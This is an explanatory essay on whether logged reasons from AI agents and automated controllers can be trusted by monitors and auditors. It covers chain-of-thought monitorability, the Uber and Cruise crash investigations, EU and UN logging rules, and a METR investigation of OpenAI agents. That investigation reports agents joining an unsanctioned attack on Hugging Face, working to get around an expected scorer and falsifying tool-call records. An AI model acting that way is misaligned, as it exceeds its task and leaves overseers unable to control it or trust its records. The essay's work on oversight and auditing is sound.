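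The necessity argument still holds for problems above the new limit, but it now covers fewer of them. The figure comes from mathematics problems and does not carry over directly to control problems. However, many routine control decisions, such as when to start a heat pump before a cold evening, are probably much easier than a 40-minute competition problem. A model like Astra tends to write out reasoning for such decisions even though it does not need the reasoning to make them.

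The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Ifeng notes that the institute explicitly instructed the models to do this and gave no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

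Outside researchers had raised the same concern when Astra came out in September. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports their view that the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. The 2025 joint paper had recommended that developers publish monitorability tests with each model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability that includes an evaluation by the UK institute.

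### Getting more information from the reasoning

An operator can make a model easier to monitor without further training by setting it to reason for longer. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model at a high reasoning setting can match a larger one at a low setting and be easier to monitor, although it uses more computing power in total.

They also improved monitorability by asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning from the agent's replies. The agent wrote these replies after it had acted, so their usefulness is further evidence that a record can help a monitor detect what an agent did without being part of what produced the action.

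Training could go further by making the action depend on the text. Khanzadeh proposes using the faithfulness score from Project Ariadne as a reward. In its simple form, this would be a bad incentive because the score is high when the answer changes after somebody inserts a false step. An agent could earn the reward by accepting the false claim about the climate. Causal self-talk, the method tested on the duck-finding agent, avoids this problem because once the agent's memory is gone, following a correct message is the best way to earn the ordinary reward. A general-purpose agent would need a similar setup.

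Developers could also reward the reasoning directly, for example for using valid steps or being shorter. Korbak and colleagues warn that this might make the text a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions. It pushes the model to write reasoning that scores well, a pressure that rewarding only outcomes avoids. But Korbak and colleagues do not rule out rewarding the reasoning, because it might also teach a model to reason more safely. If such training greatly improved a model's behaviour and reduced monitorability only slightly, they think a developer could reasonably accept the loss.

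OpenAI deliberately tried a simple form of grading models' reasoning, and its tests detected the resulting decline in monitorability. It also graded some models' reasoning by accident during RL, then investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected how well monitors could read those models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

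## What an auditor can conclude from a record

Most of the tests described so far take the record itself for granted. In an investigation, the record may be the first thing in doubt. An auditor may want to establish four separate things:

1. The record is complete and nobody has altered it.
2. Running the controller again on the recorded inputs reproduces the action.
3. Changing the factor that the stated reason cites changes the action.
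4. This holds across the cases that matter, and not only in the one examined.

A record can pass some of these checks and fail others. In the two-hour heater example, a log with the false entry "power is cheap now" could still be complete and unaltered, and solving the logged problem again would give the same half degree of heating.

| To establish | What the auditor needs | Main cost | Who can do it |
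|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A second recorder, or a copy that someone else holds | Low, but somebody must arrange it beforehand | Anyone with access to both copies |
| Replay | Recorded inputs and the exact software version | Keeping old versions in working order | The developer, or an outsider with the software |
| Intervention | A working controller and permission to edit its inputs or text | At least two runs per reason, more if there are backup causes | The developer, or an outsider with the same access |
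| Coverage | Many randomly chosen records, plus separate tests of rare situations | Hundreds or thousands of interventions | A developer, regulator or laboratory with lasting access |

The computation an intervention requires varies widely. The solver for the Brussels house stops after two seconds at most, so testing 300 reasons by solving the problem twice for each would take no more than 20 minutes, if the log contains everything needed to solve it again. FAX, the claim-checking system for game policies, would need nearly 12 million tokens for 300 questions.

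Replay is also less conclusive for a language model, which usually picks its words partly at random. If an agent takes an action in 30% of runs, a single rerun will miss it 70% of the time, and ten reruns will all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). One failed replay therefore doesn't show that somebody altered the record.

Outsiders often have too little information to begin an investigation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which doesn't include an agent's chain of thought. The paper recommends that investigators get activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools.

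### The Uber crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the driving system registered.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
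|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

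Each time the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it recognized an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. The system then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

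The log also shows that the car was already slowing slightly 1.5 seconds before impact because of a plan the system had made at 3.6 seconds, to slow down for a right turn at the next intersection. An auditor could otherwise mistake the slowing for a late reaction to the pedestrian, since the system first placed the object partly in the car's way at 1.5 seconds.

Investigators could check the human operator's account in the same way. She told them she had been interacting with the system's tablet moments before the crash, but its data showed no interaction during the last 19 minutes, and video showed her looking down for five of the last six seconds.

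Uber supplied the main dataset and, at the investigators' request, a playback of it. The Volvo's control modules had recorded some of the same information, and the NTSB found the two sources consistent on how the car moved. This agreement is good evidence that the speeds and timings are genuine, but weaker evidence for the classifications, which the Volvo modules did not record.

Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This supports the NTSB's account, but Uber had made several changes by then: the software kept an object's history, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and no longer suppressed emergency braking. The simulation does not show which of these changes would have been enough to prevent the crash. To find out, someone would have to restore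 the old software and change one feature at a time.

Volvo tested a different factor, its standard emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. It simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Varying the scene makes the result less dependent on one exact reconstruction, although Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

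The NTSB could not answer all its questions from the vehicle's log. It needed interviews, phone records and company policies to conclude that the operator's failure to monitor the road was the probable cause of the crash, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture was the source of several contributing factors.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it moved to pull over. Cruise (2024) published a report by its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, with a redacted technical review by the engineering company Exponent.

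Exponent traced the dragging to an error in how the software classified the impact. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors used to locate it had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore moved towards the edge of the road instead of making the emergency stop it would have made for a frontal collision. It started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped.

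"Side collision" was a faithful reason for pulling over, but it was false. The heater made the same kind of error when it predicted a cold second hour because its model did not account for the new windows. An auditor who checked only whether the stated reason caused the action would have found nothing wrong with the log entry.

Exponent calls this misjudgment the root cause and lists a map error as a contributing factor. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre should have ended, but the edge of that lane was in the wrong place on the map. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still, so both pass the but-for test. Calling one of them the root cause is a judgment about which matters more. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published a recall document that also links the unwanted pull-over to the collision-detection software.

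The same record can support different verdicts. Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the published timelines and finds that braking when the pedestrian entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have prevented contact. The car had also predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for the possibility that the two might hit each other. These findings are compatible with Exponent's. The disagreement is over whether to compare the car with a typical driver or with what its own sensors and brakes made possible.

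A log limited to the car's reasons would also have left out the pedestrian's legs, which one of the car's cameras showed throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them, so they played no part in its decision to keep moving. Investigators could find this omission only because they had the raw video.

Cruise had the full 45-second video by the morning after the crash, and more than 100 employees knew the car had dragged a pedestrian before the company met regulators that day. According to Quinn Emanuel, employees played or tried to play the video in these meetings but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. Journalists saw a shorter version that ended before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. A forensic review could not establish which video the company showed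 California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The completeness of an outside auditor's record therefore depends on what the company hands over as well as on what the car recorded.

### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test joined an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes what three outside researchers learned in six days at OpenAI.

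The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a board the agents used to communicate. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Agents had falsified tool-call records in over 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents did not seem inclined to alter their written reasoning. METR was not sure why, so investigators cannot rely on written reasoning being unaltered in future cases.

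The records were still good enough to establish the order of events and to show that agents often recognized the attack as outside their task. They also showed that the agents expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. Much of the agents' work went into getting around this check, which OpenAI had not implemented. As with the Cruise car, the belief seems to explain the behaviour even though it was wrong.

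The agents' motives are harder to establish. METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining. The model counted 97 that mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, 89 that mentioned finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 that mentioned helping their peers. The categories overlap, and METR did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail.

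Even perfect classifications would show only what the agents wrote. To test the main motive, a researcher could restart an agent just before it joined, tell it that Hugging Face held no information about the scorer, and record whether it still took part. METR could not do this for the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted access after the incident. Those were sensible security measures, but supervised experiments on a sealed copy would be one way to test the motives while keeping the model secure.

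Because there was so much text, METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided. Sol once missed a large amount of data, and another time it invented differences between two datasets. It was also one of the models involved in the attack. METR did not catch it lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. Part of the investigation therefore relies on a language model's after-the-fact accounts, which need the same checks as any other such accounts.

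UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* raises the concern that investigators of future incidents may have less evidence if models become harder to monitor. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) cites the Hugging Face attack in arguing that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability.

### How far a clean sample goes

An investigation explains one event. An auditor who wants to know whether a controller's reasons are generally faithful has to test a sample. Suppose a share *p* of all records is unfaithful, and the auditor tests *n* records picked at random. The chance of finding no failures is

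(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Anything higher would make a clean sample even less likely:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Records tested, no failures | Upper bound on the unfaithful share |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure among 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

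The calculation assumes that the test catches every unfaithful reason. If it catches only 80% of them, 300 clean results bound the share of unfaithful reasons at about 1.25% (1% ÷ 0.8). The records must also be independent, and 300 entries from one cold week may mostly repeat the same decision. If the policy is retrained, the auditor needs a new sample. The auditor should choose the records after the controller has written them, so that nobody can tailor those records to the audit.

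Even a perfect random sample supports a conclusion only about ordinary operation. If one record in 10,000 comes from an emergency, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including one. If every reason logged in an emergency were false, those false reasons would make up only 0.01% of all records, far below the bound.

The two crashes show how rare the important cases can be. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The San Francisco collision was the first in more than five million miles in which a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian. If Cruise had kept one record per mile, a random sample of 300 records would have had a 0.006% chance of including the one for that collision.

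Emergencies therefore need their own sample, and an auditor again needs about 300 clean checks to bound the share of unfaithful reasons at 1%. Few operators will have that many real emergencies. The auditor can simulate more, but the bound then applies to the mix of emergencies that somebody thought to simulate. The auditor would learn little from either sample about a kind of accident that nobody had imagined.

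### What the rules require

The EU AI Act has separate provisions on logs and explanations. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Suppliers and the organizations using the systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. When a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

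The right to an explanation mostly does not apply to the controllers in this field. It excludes AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Both provisions also largely exclude cars, because separate EU laws govern their approval.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for both the logging duties and the right in Article 86. Under the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025, the logging duties start by December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, and by August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The package doesn't change the date for Article 86, but it postpones the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the right may have little practical effect until those rules apply.

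Since January 2021, UN Regulation No. 157 has applied to systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The car must store a timestamped entry for events such as the system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over, or beginning an emergency manoeuvre. Some entries include a reason. For example, the entry for a takeover request shows whether a planned or an unplanned event led to it. The regulation also requires protection against tampering, but it does not require the second-by-second classifications that explained the Uber crash.

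None of these rules requires anyone to change the stated factor and check whether the action changes. The regulation on cars comes closest to ensuring a complete record, and Article 86 comes closest to ensuring a stated reason. A false explanation would presumably not satisfy Article 86, which requires "clear and meaningful explanations", but the Act has no test for detecting one.

### When the explainer and the reader want different things

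*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations produced after a decision cannot do what such laws expect of them. Engineers debugging their own controller want the true cause, and a misleading explanation only wastes their time. But a bank that has refused someone a loan has an incentive to give an explanation that is hard to challenge, because the customer may use it to contest the decision.

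The bank has a lot of discretion in how it explains a decision, because LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search can each give a different account of it, and there is no agreed truth to show which is right. For the heating policy with two sensors, SHAP gave most of the credit to the sensors, while one setting of LIME ranked the hour first. The customer has only one decision and one explanation, and can check at most that they are consistent. Explanations can also be designed to mislead.

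Bordt and colleagues then argue that an examiner with enough access to test the explanation properly would no longer need it, because the examiner could test the decisions themselves, for instance for discrimination. They think other mechanisms could often serve the law's aims better. Where society will not trust the company with any discretion, they would forbid black-box models and favour models that people can read directly.

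This argument is convincing for a customer with no access to the model, but it applies less well to values that a controller records while computing an action. Uber had a stake in the Tempe investigation, but it could not choose afterwards among several equally valid accounts of how its software had classified the pedestrian 2.6 seconds before impact. Uber could in principle have falsified the entry, which is why a second recorder is worth having.

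Whether a tested explanation is redundant also depends on the question. Testing decisions directly is a good way to find out whether a bank treats two groups differently, but it is much less efficient for finding out why one car pulled over on one evening, because the investigator could change thousands of things. A stated reason, even from an interested party, gives the investigator a place to start. If the reason fails the test, the investigator also learns something about the party that offered it.

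Institutions can reduce the conflict, though they rarely remove it. US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to be guarded with the agency's investigators. Quinn Emanuel, by contrast, was reporting on its own clients. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) observes that these included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's.

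METR took no payment from OpenAI, and the two agreed on the questions to investigate. But OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.
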